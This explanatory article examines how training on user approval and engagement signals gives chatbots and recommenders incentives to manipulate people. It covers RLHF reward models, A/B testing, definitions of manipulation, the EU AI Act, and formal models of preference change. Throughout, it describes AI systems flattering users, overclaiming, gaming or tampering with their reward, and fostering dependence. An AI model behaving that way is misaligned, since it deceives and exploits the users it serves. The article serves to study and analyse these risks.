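# How rewards based on user approval or engagement give AI systems an incentive to manipulate people

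## What are approval and engagement rewards, and why do developers use them?

Companies often train chatbots and recommender systems (software that picks the next video, post or product to show someone) on signs that people liked what they got. Approval rewards come from people's judgments, such as when a paid rater picks the better of two answers or a user clicks a thumbs-up. Engagement rewards come from what people do, such as sending another message, following a link or coming back the next day. Both rewards go up when a system serves people better, but they can also go up when it flatters people, misleads them or changes what they want. Developers can't tell from the reward alone which of these happened.

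### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off. It gets a reward of 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many trials, training makes the choices that led to more reward more frequent, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The reward signal is the number that training increases, and the policy is the rule for choosing what to do in each situation.

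Even a thermostat's reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the owner wants. The owner wants a warm room, but the reward depends on the thermometer reading. Warming the thermometer while leaving the room cold would earn the same reward, but a thermostat with one switch can't do that.

For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is a whole reply, and the policy is the language model, which gives every possible reply some probability. Training starts from a model that already writes fluent text. In the standard set-up, each trial is one reply to a fixed prompt, so the reward doesn't depend on what the user does afterwards unless the developer includes later behaviour in it, for example by using engagement signals.

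That leaves the question of what number to give a reply, since there is no thermometer for good answers.

### Rewards from human judgment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's feedback to determine the reward. The method, which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, has three steps.

The developer begins by collecting comparisons. Raters see a prompt with two replies and mark which one they prefer, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually reduce these ratings to a winner and a loser. Comparisons are popular because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But even if both replies are wrong, one of them still wins. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

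Raters cannot keep up with all the replies that training produces, so the next step is to fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts their verdicts. It gives each reply a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If a reward model gives reply A a score of 2 and reply B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. With scores of 4 and 1, it is 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so 102 and 101 also give 73%. During fitting, the penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the 73% case, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small. The data record which reply won but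 not why, so a reward model will learn any feature that separates winners from losers, whether that is accuracy, length or warmth.

In the third step the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more probable. Left unchecked, this can end in text that scores well and reads terribly; Lambert mentions endless repetition and sudden switches of language. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training maximises

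average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL is short for Kullback-Leibler divergence. Developers compute it by sampling replies from the new policy, dividing each reply's probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio. It is zero when the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy shifts towards replies that the starting model would rarely write.

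The factor β sets how heavily training penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. Suppose two replies were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 1. If β is 1, training ends with the higher-reward reply 2.7 times as likely as the other, and if β is 0.2, 148 times as likely. A lower β therefore means more optimisation pressure, which is the degree to which training favours high-reward replies over what the model would have said before. Most RLHF in 2026 still uses the KL penalty, according to Lambert. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it is the same for a shift towards flattery as for an equally large shift towards accuracy.

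This method doesn't require paid raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart emoji, then trained a chatbot partly on that prediction.

### Selection without training

A developer can also apply a reward without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N replies to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. This changes what users see without changing the model. Suppose one in ten replies opens with a compliment, and the reward model scores those replies above all others. Then 34% of the replies users see will open with a compliment when N is 4, and 81% will when N is 16. If the developer then trains the model to imitate the winning replies, a method called rejection sampling, the model also learns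 the habit. Lambert reports that successful uses of rejection sampling have generated 10 to 30 or more replies per prompt.

A/B tests do the same with whole models. The company randomly assigns users to the current version or a candidate, compares how the groups behave, and keeps the version that did better. Random assignment makes this a sound way to learn which version users respond to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the data the company examines in such tests.

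*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) defines two measures of engagement with Meta's social chat characters. The tests ran for a week, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. "Engagement breadth" is the share of periods in the week in which a user engaged at all, averaged over everyone in the group. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Depth leaves out people who never engaged, so a version that drove casual users away could score higher on it, which is one reason to look at both measures.

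Developers who release whichever version users prefer are optimising for user approval, even when no user data enters training. If a company trains five candidate models purely on textbooks and releases the one that gets the most thumbs-up clicks, the released model will have whatever traits won those clicks. A single test has a small effect, since it chooses among a handful of versions while training sifts through a vast number of replies. But each round usually starts from the last winner, so the effects can add up. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions.

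### What the signals measure

Developers have many signals to choose from, and each of them responds to more than the quality it is supposed to track.

| Signal | What it is meant to measure | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters' comparisons | Which reply is better under the developer's guidelines | Length, formatting, a strong opening, agreement with the rater |
| Thumbs-up, or fewer thumbs-down | Whether the reply was helpful and accurate | A warm goodbye, a long answer where a question back was needed |
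| Emoji reactions | Whether the reply delighted the user | A cheerful tone, saying "bye" |
| Continuing to chat | Interest and satisfaction | An incomplete answer, a question at the end of every reply |
| Session length | Sustained interest | Slow or roundabout help |
| Return visits | Lasting usefulness | Habit, loneliness, a problem left unsolved |
| Clicks | Interest in an item | A misleading headline, a place at the top of the page |

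The entries for raters are biases that Lambert describes as common in comparison data. The entries for thumbs come from Meta's logs. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and click it after getting a concrete answer, so a model of thumbs-up clicks undervalues clarifying questions. Users also tend to click it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Counts of chats, sessions, visits and clicks have a more basic problem, because they are the same whatever the user's reasons.

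These distortions can work in opposite directions. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, since people often leave one as they sign off. A reward for hearts therefore favours ending the conversation, while a reward for continued chat favours prolonging it.

Training a reward model on user feedback loses more information. Han and colleagues read replies that had received hearts and found encouraging messages, friendly endings, and factual answers that users seemed to take as correct. But the reward model they trained on those hearts was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Some of the models that Nie and colleagues built to predict user reactions relied on the mood of earlier messages or the type of conversation, when they should have relied on the latest reply. Romantic role-play and image requests,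 for example, draw different shares of positive reactions.

These signals still carry information. A thumbs-down, as OpenAI puts it, "usually means something went wrong", and a developer who ignored it would miss real faults. Han and colleagues also checked whether users' reactions on their first day were associated with still being active in the second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the rate of heart reactions went with 8% higher odds of staying, and the same increase in the thumbs-up rate went with 5% higher odds. For thumbs-down, the odds were 7% lower. The analysis controlled for differences such as how many prompts people sent on the first day, but the result is still a correlation, and people who already like chatbots may both click hearts and come back. Staying is also a form of engagement, so the result doesn't show that approval reflects benefit to users.

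### Why developers use them

The most obvious reason to use these rewards is cost. Lambert estimates that good comparison data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries spread over about six weeks, as a small one. User reactions are a by-product of running the service, and a large service collects many of them even if few messages get one. Only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant receive a heart, but Han and colleagues had 100,000 hearted replies to train on, which at that rate corresponds to roughly 100 million messages.

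Help is also hard to score directly. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check whether a message consoled someone or which of two poems is better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, says developers use proxies because what people truly prefer is expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe.

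Han and colleagues also make an argument about whose preferences should count: paid raters apply guidelines that researchers wrote, and may not want what ordinary users want. This argument has some merit, especially for personalisation. A rater cannot know that one user likes short answers and another wants every step spelled out, but each user's own reactions are evidence of these preferences. However, guidelines can require raters to check facts before choosing, while users can click a heart without checking anything.

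Finally, developers make money when people use their products, through subscriptions and advertising. Recommender systems have relied on clicks, views and likes for years, and Han and colleagues cite them as a model for their own method. Nie and colleagues state that their goal is to raise engagement. Their product offers entertainment and company, and time spent reflects what users want more closely when they are chatting with a fictional character for fun than when they want a tax question answered.

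Han and colleagues call the heart only a practical proxy for satisfaction. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a reliable guide to quality once people or a training process optimise for it. Wang and colleagues describe how reward and quality tend to rise together early in RLHF. Stronger optimisation then moves the policy towards unusual replies. The reward model saw few examples of these, and superficial features dominate their scores. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Here the model does get better at earning the reward, on new prompts as well as old. More thumbs-up data would make predictions of thumbs-up clicks more accurate, but it would not narrow the gap between a click and a good answer.

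## When does influencing a user count as manipulation, or as treating the user as an object?

Every useful answer influences the person who reads it. Someone who learns when the last train leaves may leave home earlier, for example. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which has to change what students believe to earn its reward and to be useful. A workable definition of manipulation has to depend on how the influence works or on what it does to the person. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed, would include the maths system and any chatbot that explains something.

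### Four marks of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues discuss four features that a definition of manipulation could use (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and the problems with each, but they don't settle on a single definition.

A system has an incentive to do whatever raises its reward in training. Causal diagrams can make this precise by showing whether the system's actions affect its reward through their effect on the user. But a system may never learn the behaviour that raises its reward, for example because it had too little training. A language model can also learn manipulative behaviour that nobody rewarded, by imitating novels and web pages. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to explain a significant share of the manipulation learned in practice.

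Intent separates a systematic pattern from chance, since a system that tries out random replies during training will sometimes mislead someone by accident. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't require consciousness. One possible test is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts. If flattery stops working on a user and a chatbot switches to guilt and then to false urgency, regaining its influence each time, it seems to be planning. Flattery that continues even when it doesn't work looks more like a habit. Researchers haven't agreed on how much adaptation is enough to show intent.

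Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It matters because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. It is hard to measure because asking people whether a system changed them can prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what a person must be unaware of for an influence to count as covert. Most users don't know how their chatbot was trained, so if that were enough, nearly every reply would be covert.

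To judge whether a system harmed someone, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing people with how they were at the start doesn't work, because people change anyway, often for the better. For a feed, the alternative could be random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and each could give a different answer. Even after choosing an alternative, people will disagree about whether a shift in someone's political views is a harm.

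### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

An influential philosophical account, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. AI researchers still use similar definitions. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective they can't see.

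However, some manipulation is obvious. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Covertness is therefore better used as a warning sign of manipulation than as a requirement for it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) likewise treats covertness as a useful proxy that sometimes misleads.

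Two other kinds of account define manipulation by trickery or by pressure. Trickery accounts define it as getting someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, undeserved guilt or a fixation on something irrelevant. This covers deception but has trouble with nagging. Pressure accounts define it as pressure that leaves someone worse off for refusing but falls short of coercion, which includes nagging but leaves out lies. Counting either trickery or pressure as manipulation covers most cases but doesn't explain what they have in common, and some philosophers, including Shlomo Cohen, have concluded that manipulation has no exact boundary.

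The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method shows those people good reasons. This account fits approval rewards well, because training on approval gives a sound argument and an appealing error the same reward if raters like both equally. Applied strictly, Klenk's account would make even a correct answer manipulative if it came from such training. It makes more sense to treat the lack of care as a matter of degree: a developer who pays raters to check facts shows more concern for reasons than one who trains on heart emojis. Appeals to emotion can also be non-manipulative on this account. Graphic warnings about smoking work through fear, but the fear is reasonable because smoking is dangerous.

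Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong. Susser and colleagues think it undermines autonomy, the ability to make one's own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need to test for a loss of autonomy instead of assuming it.

### Can a model without intentions manipulate?

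People can manipulate others without consciously planning to. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do something, plus recklessness about the means, and needn't be aware of having that aim. Kate Manne, another philosopher, describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, which is a way of making them feel guilty, though she has no conscious plan to do so. A natural objection is that a language model can't manipulate anyone because it has no aims and only produces likely text, but manipulation by people requires less than this objection suggests.

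A model may lack even the mental states that recklessness requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out notifications and keeps those that raise engagement. The algorithm could end up with messages that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say this is manipulation in a looser sense, and others attribute it to designers who didn't take enough care.

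The objection that an AI system lacks intent is somewhat reasonable as an argument about blame, since it makes little sense to resent an algorithm. It is much weaker as an argument against protecting users, because messages affect them the same way whether or not anyone intended it. A test for planning might also miss a fixed habit of flattery, even though training kept the habit because it earned reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that talking about a system's intent doesn't excuse its designers.

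### People as means and people as objects

Immanuel Kant's rule, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means of getting to work, but not merely as a means, because the driver agreed to the job and has their own reasons for doing it. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason works as well for them as a sound one if it moves the person.

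Martha Nussbaum's essay *Objectification* (1995) identifies seven features of treating a person as a thing. Only some of them apply to a system that treats a user's mood or beliefs as variables to set.

| Feature | Meaning | Fit with a system that maximises approval or engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | Using the person as a tool | Good: a change in mood matters only through its effect on the reward |
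| Denial of autonomy | Treating the person as unable to direct their own life | Good, unless the reward gives weight to what the user agreed to |
| Inertness | Treating the person as passive | Poor: the reward depends on the user choosing to click, reply or return |
| Fungibility | Treating people as interchangeable | Good for averages, where one user's extra hour offsets another's lost hour; poor for personalised replies |
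| Violability | Treating the person as having no boundaries | Partial: no belief or feeling is off limits unless the developer makes it so |
| Ownership | Treating the person as something to buy or sell | Poor, although companies do sell access to users' attention |
| Denial of subjectivity | Treating the person's feelings as unimportant | Partial: the system may predict feelings well but give them no weight of their own |

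A chatbot can deny a user's subjectivity even while tracking their feelings closely, because knowing when a user is sad makes it easier to exploit that sadness. This differs from the usual picture of objectification, in which people ignore others' feelings. Nussbaum also thinks context matters. For example, using a partner's stomach as a pillow is harmless if the partner doesn't mind and the relationship as a whole treats them as more than a pillow.

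An AI system treats a user as an object when the user's reasons and consent place no limit on how it changes them. Representing a person with numbers isn't enough to objectify them, since every optimiser treats its surroundings as variables. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room, and the maths tutor does it with a student's knowledge. But the tutor moves the student towards a state the student wants, mostly by giving them reasons, and the student can stop. A companion app that made someone feel lonely so they would keep chatting would objectify them, because it would be setting their mood to a value they would reject, without regard for their consent.

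### The legal test in the EU

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits some forms of manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
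- These have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still break the first ban. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

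The Commission answers several of the philosophers' questions in its guidelines. The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, for example when a system learns to manipulate by gaming human feedback. It doesn't cover merely incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions. Techniques that people notice but can't resist still count. Consent can matter, so a language app may use subliminal teaching if it is open about this and users freely choose it. The Commission's rationale, which is close to Kant's, is to prevent AI from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends".

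The harm condition makes the ban much narrower than most philosophical definitions of manipulation. One of the Commission's examples of significant harm involves a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. An app that uses a human-like design to raise engagement, but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, falls outside the ban, although the two apps might look alike for months.

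The guidelines are also not binding. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The bans took effect in February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement.

In September 2026 the Commission proposed a more direct rule for children, the KIDS Act. Companion apps open to minors, and some general chatbots, would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Because the rule covers the product's design, a regulator wouldn't need to show that a user's decision had been distorted. But Roeingh points out that it's unclear where engagement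 ends and dependency begins.

### Four cases

A chatbot gives a smoker accurate figures on lung disease, and the smoker decides to quit. This is persuasion on all of these accounts, because the aim is open and the reasons are good. But true statements can also manipulate. Carroll and colleagues note that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real crashes, a selection of facts that makes flying seem more dangerous than it is.

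**Flattery.** A user shares a weak business plan and the chatbot calls it brilliant. This is trickery, because it gives the user a false belief about the plan. The influence is also partly hidden, because the user can see the praise but not that training rewarded it. If the user had asked for a pep talk, the case for calling this manipulation would be much weaker. Article 5 would probably apply only if the praise was more than an incidental error and serious harm was likely, for example because the user was about to invest their savings.

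A user types "goodnight" and a companion chatbot replies that it will be lonely without them. The user can see how the reply is meant to influence them, so the hidden-influence account fits poorly, although the commercial motive may be hidden. Carroll and colleagues classify influence that people notice but don't agree to as coercion. That label doesn't fit well either, because they also describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and this user can close the app. The pressure account fits best. The trickery account also applies if the chatbot has no feelings to hurt, because the user then has no reason to feel guilty. Months of dependence could count as significant harm under Article 5, though one late night does not.

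Over a year, a video feed might move someone from cooking videos to angry political clips, which hold their attention for longer. Each video may be honest, and the viewer chooses to watch it, but they may not notice the overall change. Intent is hard to establish because the feed might have been following a shift in taste that was already under way. Whether the viewer was harmed depends on what they would have watched otherwise. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is hard to apply because a regulator would need to link the feed to a distorted decision and a significant harm. It is easier to argue that the feed treated the viewer as an object, provided the system was changing their tastes to raise its reward.

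### When the user's standards change too

The viewer in the last case might come to prefer the political clips and say they are happy with the feed. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a general problem for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human goals or values. A long relationship with an AI system can change those goals, but researchers often assume that they are stable and exist before the interaction.

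Socioaffective alignment is about how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological relationship it forms with its user, as each influences the other. Kirk and colleagues focus on conflicts within one person, such as between comfort now and well-being later, and contrast this with sociotechnical work, which looks at institutions, markets and conflicts between groups. Perceiving a relationship is enough to affect the user, even if the AI feels nothing. Kirk and colleagues expect this perception to become more common as systems remember past conversations, adapt to individuals and take on more tasks. Their argument is mostly conceptual, and they note that there is surprisingly little empirical research on how AI changes people's preferences.

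If they are right, a user's approval is weaker evidence that an influence was benign, because the influence may have produced the approval. But friends and teachers also change what people want, so a change in preferences doesn't prove manipulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want to be influenced, for instance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. The earlier answer is useful because it predates the influence, but it can conflict with the company's interests, since some users will say they want to spend less time on the site.

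## Why does rewarding approval or engagement pay for changing people?

Feedback depends on both the reply and the person who receives it. Someone who trusts a chatbot may give a thumbs-up to an answer that a sceptic would mark down. A system therefore has an incentive to change the person giving feedback whenever doing so would increase its reward.

### From reply to reward

A reply can change a person's beliefs, mood or tastes. The change affects what they click, rate or write next, and that feedback sets the reward. Suppose a chatbot tells a novelist that her critics are jealous. If she believes it, she may discount other people's criticism, value the chatbot's praise more and rate the chatbot higher the following week, even though its advice hasn't improved.

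A causal influence diagram shows such a chain. Squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for the reward. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what information the system has when it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, an incentive to use some variable as a tool for getting reward. This incentive can exist only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

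Their example is a feed that picks posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the opinions lie on the causal path from posts to clicks. Changing them could get more clicks if, for instance, an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The opinions the user held before opening the feed also affect the clicks, but the feed can't change those, so it has no control incentive over them. One remedy is to cut the path, for example by rewarding the feed for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes.

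A numerical example shows what the definition measures. Suppose a candid answer earns an approval of 0.6 every turn. Flattery earns only 0.5 at first, but it makes the user dependent on the chatbot, and a dependent user gives the next answer 0.9 whatever it is. Over two turns, candour earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and flattery earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. If the chatbot flattered the user but left them in the state that candour would have, a candid second answer would earn 0.6, for a total of 1.1. Flattery therefore gains 1.4 − 1.1 = 0.3 by changing the user, which outweighs the 0.1 it loses on the first turn.

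In symbols, let U be the total reward, X the user's state, and X_d the state that some decision d would have produced. A control incentive on X exists if, for every best policy, some choice of d makes

E[U with X replaced by X_d] ≠ E[U]

where E stands for the expected value.

A control incentive isn't the same as an incentive to manipulate, since even a good maths tutor has a control incentive on what its students know. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so a developer can't use it to find out whether flattery or accuracy earns more reward. Control incentives also leave out side effects. A feed that makes someone tired by keeping them up late has no control incentive on their tiredness if the tiredness doesn't affect their clicks.

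Many developers keep collecting feedback and retraining their reward models, so a system that changes its users' preferences can change its own reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, discuss feedback tampering, in which a system inappropriately influences the training or updating of its own reward function. If a chatbot convinces its users that long answers show care, they will start to prefer long answers, and the next reward model will score long answers higher. If the chatbot instead adds a compliment because the existing reward model scores compliments highly, the reward model stays the same, and Everitt and colleagues classify this as gaming the reward.

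### How many turns count

In the example, whether flattery gets more reward than candour depends on the time horizon, which is how much of the future the reward covers. Candour gets more over one turn (0.6 against 0.5), but flattery gets more over two or more turns, and its lead grows by 0.3 with each extra turn.

The table also includes a third strategy, overclaiming, which means presenting a guess as certain. It earns 0.7 at first because the confident tone persuades the user that the answer is right. The user then discovers the mistake, loses trust and gives 0.4 on every later turn.

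| Turns counted | Candour throughout | Flattery first | Overclaiming first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 4.3 |

With these numbers, staying candid throughout never earns the most. Training on single turns favours overclaiming, and training on longer conversations favours flattery. A chatbot could also stay candid until the last turn and then overclaim, but over two turns that earns 1.3, less than flattery does. Candour could earn the most with other numbers, for example if users rated flattery harshly enough, but a developer can't count on that.

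*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes three effects of a longer horizon. It lets training discover kinds of influence that take many steps, such as building dependence. It also gives influence more time to make up for any reward lost at first. But it can make the reward reflect long-term harms that a short horizon misses, such as lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, which attracts clicks but later annoys viewers.

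They also proved a result about the second effect for cases where the person has two possible states, the system can move them from the first to the second but not back, and nothing happens by chance. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, changing the person is the best policy over a long enough horizon. This holds however much reward the system loses at first, provided the loss is finite. Even if the first flattering reply in the example earned −10, flattery would be ahead by the 37th turn.

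Developers often give later rewards less weight, which weakens this effect but may not remove it. In an endless conversation, flattery still gets more total reward than candour whenever each turn has more than a quarter of the weight of the one before.

Single-turn training avoids rewarding dependence that raises ratings later. It still rewards influence that happens before the rating, because raters read the reply first, and a confident, friendly answer may change what they believe and how they feel before they rate it. Carroll and colleagues suggest understanding sycophancy in RLHF as an example of this influence, in which training rewards whatever persuades the rater to choose a reply, including flattery, an air of authority and leaving things out. When the rater is a paid worker, the incentive is to influence the worker, but users are affected too because the trained model writes to them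 in the same style.

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest total viewing session. It doesn't plan ahead, but its predictions include what happens after the video. Carroll and colleagues show that if the company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains it on the results, it will approach the best long-term policy, as long as its predictions are accurate enough. In the earlier example, a chatbot that scored each reply by the approval it expected over two turns would choose flattery, even though it chose only one reply at a time. Real recommenders have noisy predictions, changing audiences and filters that add variety, and nobody has measured how much these weaken the effect.

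Two papers suggest that language models still mostly learn from short-term feedback. *Position* (2026), which calls for training models to support well-being, says that preference labels from single sessions put too much weight on soothing the user and keeping the conversation smooth. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes collecting preference data over longer periods and using measures of harm, such as lost skills, in training. Measuring harm directly could help. But if developers only added up approval over a longer period, they would reduce the incentive to overclaim and increase the incentive to make users dependent.

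### How selection can bring out a hidden incentive

A system can have an incentive to change people and still behave as if it didn't. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested when such incentives affect behaviour. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system causes. For example, a recommender can cause such a shift by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict, which improves its predictions just as learning what its users like would.

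They built two very simple tests that a learner passes by ignoring the chance to change its own future inputs. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for one number makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later.

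The other test has the same structure as the flattery example. At each step the learner chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so always cooperating would earn more in the long run. But the experimenters set training to count only the current reward, so they intend the learner to defect.

Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. The learners often failed when the experimenters added population-based training. This method runs many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but learners that had improved their own future situation scored better and got copied.

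This also happened when replacement took place after every step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues think correlation also contributes. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated the step before, so it tends to receive the benefit of that earlier cooperation while cooperating again, and it overestimates the value of cooperating. To test this, they ran Q-learning, a standard method, without a population and counting only immediate rewards. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

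The fix they proposed, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so whatever a learner does to one copy benefits the next learner there. This reduced failures to nearly normal levels in both tests, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and replacement was very frequent.

In a simulated news recommender, showing someone an article always increased their interest in its topic, and people used the service more if they liked the top articles. Population-based training, which selects the better-performing recommenders, made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the incentive to change users. The designers built the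 influence on users into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can amplify such influence, but not how large the effect is in real feeds.

A company that tests several chatbots on users and builds on the winner is doing something like population-based training. If each user stays with one version for a week-long test and a version makes people dependent on it on Monday, their extra visits on Friday count in its favor. The company could therefore select for dependence even if it trained every version only on single replies. This is only an inference from toy experiments.

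### Whose preferences should count?

The flattery in the example leaves the user satisfied, so we can call the result bad only if we decide that the user's original standards matter more than the new ones. Carroll and colleagues developed a mathematical model that makes this choice explicit.

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of world states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and one reward function that scores every step. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects their judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. It has a separate reward function, R_θ, for each cognitive state. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so they can change the score that the same event gets.

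In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy videos to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob currently scores being shown the videos at −100 and doing nothing at 0. Watching them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores being shown more at +100, so no policy is best by both his original scores and his new ones.

In a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it and score every day of his new life at −10.

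Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgment counts. The table gives the best policy under each.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Shows conspiracies | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Shows conspiracies | Pushes poetry until the last step |
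| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging every step | Leaves him alone | Pushes poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the system doesn't affect how they change | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Leaves him alone | Pushes poetry |
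| Privileged reward | One version chosen as the correct one | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, compared with doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

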